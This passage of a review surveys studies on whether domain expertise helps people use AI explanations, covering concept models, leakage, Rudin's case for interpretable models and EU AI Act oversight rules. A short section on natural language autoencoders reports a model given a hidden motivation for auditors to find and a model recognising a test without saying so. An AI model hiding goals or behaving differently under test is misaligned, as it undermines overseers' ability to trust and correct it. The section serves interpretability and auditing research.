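| Average rating of correct classifications | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct classifications recognised | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised | 77% | 43% |

The last two rows leave out neutral ratings. People could usually confirm a correct answer in a script they couldn't read, because matching shapes takes little knowledge. Recognising an error was much harder. A reader of English knows that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, but a newcomer to Kannada can't tell an unusual version of a digit from a different digit.

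This is good evidence that familiarity with a subject helps people spot a model's mistakes. It doesn't show that familiarity helps people use explanations, because nobody judged the digits without them. The Kannada digits might also be harder for everyone to tell apart. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images for visual similarity, which reduces this worry, but a group of Kannada readers would have been a better check.

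*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) later tested whether better examples could help. All 98 participants judged a network's classifications of Kannada digits. Half saw the training images that the network found most similar to the digit, and the other half saw typical images of the digit the network had predicted. If the network mistook a 7 for a 6, the second group saw three ordinary 6s and could notice that the 7 looked different. This group judged 70% of the classifications correctly, compared with 65% in the first group, and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16. The improvement came mostly from the network's errors, which the second group rated as less correct (2.49 against 2.83).

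*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked participants how much they already knew about each claim they assessed with an AI system. Explanations of the AI's verdict raised average agreement with it from 55.7 to 59.2 for unfamiliar claims, and from 53.5 to 55.3 for claims participants knew something about. These increases differ by less than two points, and familiarity had no significant effect on agreement. But participants had full knowledge of only 2.5% of the claims, so the comparison is mostly between knowing nothing and knowing a little.

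### Concept explanations for dermatology and blackjack

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models with clinicians and lay people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its estimates for 22 clinical concepts, such as scaling. They could also move a slider to change an estimate and see whether the model's diagnosis changed.

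The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model alone on the same images. Every clinician worked with both the model and its concepts, so they might have done just as well unaided.

The 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Here the concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. With an accurate model, people who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the recommendation. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was just significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042). Adding sliders didn't produce a significant further gain.

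The blackjack experiment shows that concept explanations can improve lay people's decisions in a game whose rules they can look up, but not whether lay people would benefit from dermatological concepts they don't understand. The two experiments differed in task, model and measure of success as well as in the participants' expertise.

### Satisfaction and trust

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helped them. In the blackjack experiment, participants rated the explanations on a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 1. Those who saw concepts from the accurate model gave an average of 0.78, and those who saw no explanations gave 0.74. The dermatology clinicians, who did see explanations, gave 0.68. In the 2025 experiment with Kannada digits, the better examples improved people's judgements but had no detectable effect on satisfaction, trust or ratings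 of helpfulness.

Explanations often raise trust among both specialists and lay people. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that when the system explained its predictions, dermatologists trusted it more and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, also found higher trust in an earlier survey of experts, beginners and people with no relevant skills. Neither result shows that the added trust was justified.

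Other early experiments found that trust depends on expertise. Ford and Keane describe a chess experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased experts' trust in a decision aid but not non-experts' trust. They suggest that experts could connect the explanation with what they already knew. In another experiment, by Nourani, King and Ragan, experts who saw the system make mistakes early trusted it less than experts who saw it succeed first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several errors. In Ford and Keane's 2022 experiment, however, people trusted the digit classifier about equally in both scripts, although they missed more than half of its errors in Kannada.

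People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Gaube and co-authors reported in 2021 that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and rely on it anyway. Behaviour can be hard to interpret too. In Furby and colleagues' study, dermatology clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the images for which they used the sliders and 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that sliders help people match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. But the clinicians chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so when they already doubted the diagnosis.

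### Predicting what the model will do

None of the studies above tests whether experts or lay people are better at predicting a model's output. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) measured this ability, but compared types of explanation rather than levels of domain knowledge. Participants learned how one model estimated a risk, such as heart disease, and then had to understand a related model, such as one for diabetes. They reproduced the second model's decisions best when the explanation showed how the two models' weights differed, but this explanation took more mental effort than the others.

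It is unclear whether experts would predict a model's output better than lay readers. A cardiologist might learn the weights faster because she already understands the features. But she might also predict what a good doctor would conclude instead of what the model would, particularly if the model has learned an odd pattern. A lay reader with no opinion about cholesterol would have only the explanation to rely on. An experiment could test this fairly easily by including a few features whose weights contradict medical knowledge.

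### Data scientists and explanation tools

Other studies examine expertise in machine learning rather than in the domain. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used either an additive model, whose curves show how each feature contributes to the prediction, or a standard tool for SHAP attributions.

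The researchers had planted faults in the data. They changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One participant, looking at the spike, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

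On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Most participants knew enough to be suspicious but didn't use that knowledge. Any adult knows that incomes don't jump for a single year of age, and a data scientist should also know how analysts fill in missing values.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on a chart that explained a single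 prediction, and 55% didn't understand it at all. Some mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27. Accuracy also varied with the form of the explanation and was higher with the additive model than with SHAP.

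*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in attitudes between ten novices and ten experts in machine learning, who used no-code software to produce and analyse three kinds of explanation. At least 80% completed each task. Novices rated the explanations more favourably, while experts were more likely to find them incomplete, though the difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.082). Novices also seemed to trust the system more, but participants' answers to related questions on the trust questionnaire didn't agree very well (low internal consistency). The novices' satisfaction is weak evidence that they understood the explanations, given how many of Kaur and colleagues' participants misread similar charts.

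### Why the results differ

In these studies, an "expert" can be a dermatologist, a 22-year-old tutor or someone who can read Arabic numerals. Some researchers define expertise by job title, some by years of practice and some by self-rated skill. Ziadeh and Knoche, who reviewed 37 user studies and found many contradictions among them, recommend reporting participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis separately. The tutoring study suggests also testing whether experts do better at the task than lay participants before either group sees a model.

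Experts may also ignore explanations they don't need. Ziadeh and Knoche note that domain experts can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of individual predictions and care more about how the model works overall. If so, an explanation could have little effect on experts even when they understand it.

The accuracy of the model chosen for a study can also determine whether experts or lay readers do better. In the tutoring study, members of the public did better than tutors because they followed a model that was usually right. When shown highlights and reasons, the public answered correctly on 92% of the examples the model got right and 16% of those it got wrong, compared with 84% and 28% for tutors. If each group had kept these rates with a model that was right less than about 61% of the time, the tutors would have done better.

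Some experiments also fail to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoided this by recording people's answers to abstract visual puzzles after they saw the prediction and again after they saw the explanation. Participants' accuracy stayed at 34% when the prediction was wrong and went from 65% to 62% when it was right. The sample was small, but the prediction seems to have had nearly all the influence on their answers.

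Most of the samples are too small to show whether explanations help experts and lay people differently. Detecting an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, like the one for the dermatologists, takes about 370 people split into two groups. Detecting a difference of that size between the gains of experts and lay people takes about 1,500 people in four groups. Testing each person both with and without explanations reduces these numbers, but 12 clinicians would still be far too few.

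The table shows how far each comparison isolates the effect of domain knowledge on the use of explanations.

| Study | Who knew more | Same task? | Compared with no explanation? | Does it isolate domain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Doctors, compared with lay people | No | Yes | No |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Tutors, in theory | Yes | Yes | No, as tutors did no better unaided |
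| Ford and Keane, 2022 | The same people, with familiar digits | Nearly | No | Only its effect on spotting errors |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | People who knew the claim | Yes | Yes | In part, as few knew much |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Dermatologists with higher self-ratings | Yes | Yes | Only among specialists |
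| Furby and colleagues | Clinicians, compared with blackjack players | No | Only for blackjack | No |

Even a well-matched comparison of experts and lay people can't rule out other differences between them, such as age, confidence or experience with computers. Only random assignment can do that, and researchers usually randomise the explanation rather than the reader's expertise. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to receive a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. This is a sound way to compare formats, but it can't compare experts with lay readers because all the participants were radiologists.

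Researchers can't randomly assign people a radiologist's expertise, but they can vary smaller amounts of knowledge. In the income experiment, anonymous features kept participants from using what they knew, and the study of faulty dog classifiers gave some participants a warning. An earlier experiment by Dikmen and Burns on peer-to-peer lending came closer to supplying domain knowledge. As Ford and Keane describe it, non-experts made investments with the help of an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, and one group also learned why each factor matters to a loan. That group made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted it less. In a stricter test using the Kannada digits, researchers could teach the script to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then show explanations to half of each group.

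## Whether the missing knowledge can be supplied to the reader

Training a radiologist takes years, so developers have tried to supply domain knowledge without training the reader. Experts can build it into the model or into the method that produces the explanations, or the reader can consult another AI system with knowledge of the subject. Someone still has to understand the domain, but perhaps not the reader. How well this works depends on what the reader must still know or take on trust.

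### Rules built into the model

Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, show how much a model can gain from an expert. In their example, two kinds of points on a chart look randomly mixed until a geographer adds the outlines of the continents. Every point of one kind turns out to be a port city, and a program that could only guess before can now classify every point correctly. They also cite drug-design experiments in which definitions of about 100 chemical structures improved one type of neural network on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63.

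A monotonic constraint is a simpler way to use expert knowledge. It allows a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. If *x* and *x*′ describe two patients who are identical except that the second has a larger tumour, the rule "risk never falls as a tumour grows" requires

risk(*x*′) ≥ risk(*x*)

Suppose a hospital has these records (the figures are invented):

| Tumour size | Patients | Died | Estimate with the constraint |
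|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 100 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 to 2 cm | 100 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 to 3 cm | 100 | 7% | 8% |
| Over 3 cm | 100 | 15% | 15% |

The drop from 9% to 7% is a difference of two deaths, which could easily be chance, but an unconstrained model might learn it. With the constraint, the closest fit gives both groups their average risk. Decision-tree software can apply the same rule by rejecting any split that would give larger tumours a lower risk.

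Developers of neural networks often use a penalty instead. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes a fairly standard method that adds terms to the error minimised in training, so that breaking a rule increases the error. This discourages violations without ruling them out. *SEANN* (2025) builds known epidemiological relationships into a network and reports better predictions from noisy data and more reliable explanations. Its tests used synthetic data, so they don't show how well the method works when some of the accepted relationships are wrong.

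A reader of the constrained tumour model needs to know that the constraint exists, even if she doesn't know enough about cancer to reject the 7%. Otherwise she may see that predicted risk never falls as tumour size increases and conclude that the model has learned something true about cancer, when its developers imposed that pattern before training. She also needs to know that the constraint applies only when comparing patients who are otherwise identical. Real patients differ in many ways, so a patient with a larger tumour may still have a lower predicted risk.

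A model can obey a sensible rule and still be wrong. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often, probably because they received prompt care. A rule that asthma never lowers risk would stop an additive model from treating it as protective, but fitting the data would still reduce asthma's contribution to zero, the lowest value the rule allows. The model would then treat asthma as irrelevant, which has the same effect as deleting its graph. Rules can also prevent discoveries. Dash and colleagues describe an early system, KBANN, in which experts' rules determined the structure of the network, and the system could refine those rules but not find new ones.

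### Concepts that carry hidden information

In a concept bottleneck model, experts choose the concepts that the model uses as intermediate steps, such as a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). People label the training images with these concepts. One part of the model learns to predict the concepts from an image, and another learns to predict the final label from the concepts. A doctor who sees that the model has got a concept wrong can correct it, and the model recalculates its prediction.

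Many of these models represent a concept as a number between 0 and 1, which can contain more information than the concept's name suggests. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as the cancer's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the image contains some trace of the spread, the model may learn to store that information in the number for grade.

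Suppose the first part of the model gives 0.75 to high-grade tumours that haven't spread and 0.95 to those that have (both numbers are invented). Both scores count as "high grade", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second part of the model can use the difference to recommend different treatments. A doctor would probably read 0.95 as greater certainty about the grade. If she corrected a wrong grade by setting it to 1, the model might recommend the treatment meant for cancers that have spread.

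Researchers call this leakage. For each concept, Parisini and colleagues calculate

leakage = *I*(*ĉ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*)

and count negative results as zero. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the final label *y*. *I*(*c*; *y*) is the amount of that uncertainty that the true concept removes, and *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) is the amount that the model's number for the concept removes. A positive score means that the number contains more information about the label than the concept itself does.

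They then compared pairs of models that did equally well on the usual tests. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how far accuracy fell below the best achievable with the true concepts.

| Synthetic data | Concept accuracy | Accuracy on the task | Shortfall after correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers, first model | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
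| Table of numbers, second model | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes, first model | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes, second model | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3D scenes, first model | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D scenes, second model | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

With the leaky models, an expert who corrected every concept accurately could make the predictions much worse.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and passing only yes-or-no values between them. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a model restricted to its named concepts can do substantially worse at its task. This is to be expected when the experts' list leaves out something important, such as whether the cancer has spread.

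Developers can also test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the concept labels no longer contain information about the image or its final label. If the retrained model still predicts well, it must be getting information some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier design that doesn't use human concept labels leaked strongly.

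A list of predicted concepts looks the same whether or not the concepts leak information, so the reader has to trust that the developers tested for leakage, or know enough about machine learning to ask. The reader must also understand the concepts, as the clinicians who used a concept model for skin lesions did.

### Features and comparison cases chosen by experts

Experts can also improve the data that software uses to produce explanations. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, tried this with LORE, which explains individual predictions. LORE creates many artificial cases similar to the real one, runs the model on them, fits a small decision tree to the results and shows the reader rules taken from that tree. Changing each feature independently would produce some impossible cases, such as a ship whose minimum speed is higher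 than its median speed.

One of their models classified the movements of 71 fishing vessels off north-west France. Experts divided the vessels' tracks into three-hour episodes, long enough to show behaviour such as trawling, and summarised each episode in nine features. The artificial cases for this model kept the speeds in a possible order. The other model predicted the level of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces from the levels of infection and travel in the previous six weeks. The experts chose six weeks because changes in travel take about three weeks to affect case numbers, and a longer period makes trends easier to see. The artificial cases for this model mostly changed gradually from week to week.

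Cappuccio and colleagues measured how much each set of artificial cases differed from the real data. Lower scores are better, but the two columns aren't on the same scale.

| How the cases were made | Ships | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 111.9 | 0.4 |
| Experts' constraints | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Automatic search without those constraints | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| Code written by a language model | 8.1 | 2.0 |

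They conclude that expert knowledge produced better cases. The results for ships support this only in part, because an automatic search without the experts' constraints did about as well as the method that used them. For COVID-19, random cases were the most like the real data. The measure may partly explain this, since it compares the artificial cases with the whole dataset, although they are supposed to resemble one particular case. A narrow set can score badly even if every case in it is realistic.

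The experts' constraints made the explanations much shorter but didn't improve them as Cappuccio and colleagues had hoped. The ship tree shrank from 153 endpoints to three and the COVID-19 tree from 136 to two, but the rules often made little sense. One predicted the second-highest level of infection if the level hadn't been second-highest two weeks earlier or highest six weeks earlier. Cappuccio and colleagues attribute this to LORE, which looks for the fewest conditions that separate the outcomes and ignores relationships between features. They call domain knowledge in the artificial cases "necessary but insufficient" for explanations that match human reasoning, though their results show only that it was insufficient.

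The reader also has to trust the experts' idea of what is realistic. The COVID-19 cases avoid sudden jumps from a low level to the highest, so the explanation gives little information about how the model would respond to an explosive outbreak, which a health official might want to know. Features designed by experts can also be hard for other people to understand. For example, one of the ship features is the logarithm of how far a vessel's distance from its starting point departs from a straight trend, which would mean little to most people who don't study ship movements.

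### Asking a language model

Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that language models could expand a rule or feature attribution with context and causal relationships learned from experts. For the loan applicant, a language model might write: "Your debt ratio of 0.6 is twice the average and added 0.9 to the log-odds. Heavy repayments leave a household exposed if its income falls." Anyone can check the first sentence against the table of contributions. The second is a reasonable statement about lending, but it doesn't describe the bank's model, which contains only a weight of 3 for the debt ratio. A reader could mistake it for the model's reasoning. It makes the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful to the model. Fluent text like this made the lay people judging moles more willing to follow the model even when it was wrong.

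Current language models can probably provide more knowledge about credit files than most loan applicants have. A prompt from an assistant to check whether anyone shared the applicant's debts could have exposed the double-counted mortgage, though only the applicant could have supplied the fact that her sister pays half. The proof that an explanation can't help an uninformed reader judge a prediction doesn't apply here, because the assistant adds knowledge from outside the bank's model.

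Domain knowledge from an AI system can be surprisingly unreliable. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three systems that can label images with concepts in place of experts. On photographs of birds, when the best system reported a concept, such as a bill shape, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, which a child could describe, the system that was right most often was right only 32% of the time and found only 30% of the concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures were too unlike the systems' training data. Much stronger models now exist and would probably do better, but the results show that people can't predict where an AI will fail from how hard they find the task.

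Accurate final predictions can hide these mistakes. Debole and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from photographs. The models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the final label, whether their concept labels came from AI systems or humans. But the average AUC for the concepts, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.32 and 0.51 with AI labels and 0.75 with human labels. Human labels didn't prevent leakage either. Debole and colleagues illustrate leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it to recognise men.

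A reader with little domain knowledge can check a language model's answer more easily if the answer comes with a test. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes an AI system that would answer questions about another model by turning each question into a testable criterion and producing data that meets it. For example, "Does this model rely on the hospital tag?" could become "How often does the prediction change when software removes the tag?" Anyone can understand the resulting count and can check some of the edited X-rays to see whether the tag is gone. It takes more knowledge to notice that the editing also blurred part of the lung. Cappuccio and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked language models to write the code for their artificial cases. The code was useful, but somebody had to validate and debug it, which they note takes skills that domain experts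 may lack.

Srinvasan and colleagues want information to flow in both directions between the machine and the person. They propose that if a person refutes a machine's explanation, this shows that they understood it. For example, an applicant who responds to an explanation citing her debt ratio by saying that her sister pays half the mortgage has shown that she understands what the ratio means. Failing to refute an explanation doesn't show whether the person understood it, since people can accept a fluent explanation without understanding it. However, a person needs some knowledge of their own to refute an explanation correctly.

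### Labelling what is inside a network

Scientists who want to learn from a neural network often look for patterns in its internal numbers. These patterns are called "internal features" here because a model's inputs are also known as features. A protein language model, for instance, learns from protein sequences by predicting missing amino acids, the units that make up proteins. To find out what one of its internal features represents, researchers can compare the places in proteins where the feature is active with a database of known biology.

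Suppose a database lists 80 positions that bind zinc, and an internal feature is active at 40 of them and at ten other positions. Then 80% of the positions where the feature is active are known zinc sites, but it is active at only half of the known sites. "Zinc binding" is a reasonable first label. The ten unlisted positions might be mistakes or zinc sites that nobody has recorded yet. Biologists could find out by measuring whether those positions bind zinc.

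With this method, the database supplies the domain knowledge, so a reader can use the labels without being able to recognise a zinc site. But the method can only label features that match something biologists have already described. An internal feature that matches nothing might represent unknown biology, a quirk of how people collected the sequences, or an accident of the method used to extract it. If researchers publish only the features they can label, the network will seem to match accepted biology more closely than it does, so they should also report how many features they couldn't label and how strongly those affect predictions. Finding out what an unlabelled feature means requires looking for what its active positions have in common and then testing the idea on new proteins, much as researchers tested their ideas about men's and women's retinas.

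General-purpose language models cover almost every subject, so no single database or expert could label everything inside them. AI systems now do much of the labelling. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons (a network's basic units) based on automated descriptions and the passages that activated each neuron most. An AI agent made some of the selections. In tests as detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

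Labelling neurons may be easier than researchers once thought. Neurons used to seem to respond to unrelated things. A well-known one in an image classifier reacted to both cats' faces and car fronts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that ordinary design problems caused much of this confusion, and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, a short label based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may not describe what it does on other inputs.

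### Turning internal activity into text

A newer method skips the labels and turns a language model's internal numbers directly into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that uses three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study, the second describes a set of its internal numbers in words, and the third tries to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

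The descriptions are easy to read and sometimes useful. In one test, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motivation and asked an auditor to find it without access to the training data that had produced it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools. The descriptions also suggested that in 16% of cases Claude recognised a test of destructive coding as a test, although it never said so in its written output.

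Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In principle, a description could still work like a leaky concept, with wording that helps the third copy in a way that has little to do with what the words mean to a person.

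Some descriptions are plainly wrong. According to one, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't. Anyone can catch such a mistake by reading the text, but Anthropic warns that mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm their findings with other methods. This takes machine-learning knowledge that most readers of the descriptions won't have.

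Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools have become more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses translations of models' internal activity in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

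## Explanations in high-stakes decisions

When a decision puts someone's health, liberty or credit at risk, people with different knowledge may need to read the explanation. A doctor, judge or loan officer knows the field but usually has only a few minutes to consider one case. A developer or auditor can study thousands of cases and test the explanation method, but may not know what a normal blood test or credit file looks like. The decision subject, the person the decision affects, often has neither kind of training, but may know facts about herself that nobody else does.

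These readers also use explanations for different purposes. The auditor has to find out whether the model is fit for use at all, the professional has to decide whether to follow it in this case, and the decision subject has to find out whether the facts are right and whether she has grounds to object. In the loan example, the table of log-odds would suit an auditor, but the applicant would get more from being told in one sentence that the bank counted the whole mortgage as hers.

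### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead of post-hoc explanations.

Her first premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, people could use the explanation instead. An approximation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

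Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation can match a model's outputs while using different features. Even if Rudin is right about how COMPAS works, courts could still have reason to object to a score that treats Black defendants worse through other features.

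An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Developers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the similarity.

Rudin states the premise about faithfulness too broadly. It applies to explanations meant to stand in for a whole model, but some explanations cover a single case and can be exactly true of it. For example, the bank's applicant would have passed with a debt ratio of 0.48. Rudin separately objects to counterfactuals because the "minimal" change may differ from one person to another. Paying off £1,000 is easy for some borrowers and impossible for others.

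Rudin also argues that readable models often lose no accuracy. She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model of three rules that software learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Its rates of true and false positives on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

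This is good evidence for data in tables with meaningful columns, and the pneumonia study supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for images and free text. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. She had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but the examples from her own work are mostly in criminal justice, energy, finance and health records.

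Rudin adds two practical costs of complicated models. One is that people find it hard to combine them with information from outside the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to allow for it, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The other is data entry. If staff mistype 1% of answers and their errors are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in a form with 130 answers is

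1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

With only age, sex and number of earlier offences to enter, it is about 3%.

She concludes with two possible rules. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

### Objections to Rudin

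Interpretable models take more work to build because somebody has to decide what counts as readable in the field, design meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts who can do this, but argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. There is also a commercial obstacle, which she thinks only policy can remove: a company can't easily charge for a formula that anyone can copy. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS itself would probably be readable if the company that sells it published the model.

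People need domain knowledge to interpret even a readable model. Anyone can apply the three Florida rules, but a judge has to know that they predict arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which people didn't necessarily understand simpler, more transparent models better. Transparency could also make people worse at correcting a model's mistakes.

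Rudin sometimes expects too much of the people reading a model's explanations. She discusses a network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, which identifies the type of machine, and says this "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable or even an explained model. Adebayo and colleagues' later experiment with planted hospital tags gives reason to doubt this for explained models, since most people who didn't know what to look for failed to reject the faulty model.

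Other critics think explanations matter less than performance. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who described the interpretability gap in heat maps, distrust post-hoc explanations as much as Rudin does, but they want hospitals to rely on thorough testing, including tests at other sites. Medicine has precedents for this. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it did so.

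Testing doesn't remove the need for domain knowledge, because someone has to choose what to test. The pneumonia model would have passed an accuracy test on patients who received the usual care, and the algorithm that selected patients for extra help predicted cost, its label, quite well. A trial comparing patient outcomes with and without the model would be more likely to expose such faults. But trials are slow, and as Rudin notes, accuracy can drop when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment.

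The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that in a sound trial a readable model misses 30 of every 100 patients who get worse and a black box misses 25. Rudin's stricter rule would allow the black box, because the readable model performs worse. The two sides would still disagree about how hard developers must first try to close the gap, and about whether the five extra missed patients outweigh the faults that staff might have found by reading the model. No general argument can settle the second question, because the number of extra missed patients and the number of faults found both depend on the hospital.

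### What European law expects of readers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, predicting reoffending and emergency patient triage (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Annex I covers regulated products, including medical devices.

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as banks or hospitals. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence,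 training and authority".

None of these articles specifies whether the competence should be in medicine or in machine learning. The duties seem to require both, since a doctor is better placed to overrule a diagnosis and a data scientist to notice that a model has begun to behave oddly. The Act requires two competent people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where each must separately confirm a match. Even there, the purpose is to double-check the result rather than to combine two kinds of expertise.

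The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed the start dates of Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, records no change to what these articles require. However, for medical devices and some other products, the European Commission may limit the duties where existing product law protects people equally well.

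The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that the people operating their AI systems had sufficient AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they now have to support the development of that literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers.

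The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a separate right for people seriously affected by a decision, who can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the uses in Annex III but not the products in Annex I. Someone refused a loan could therefore use it, but a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic device generally couldn't.

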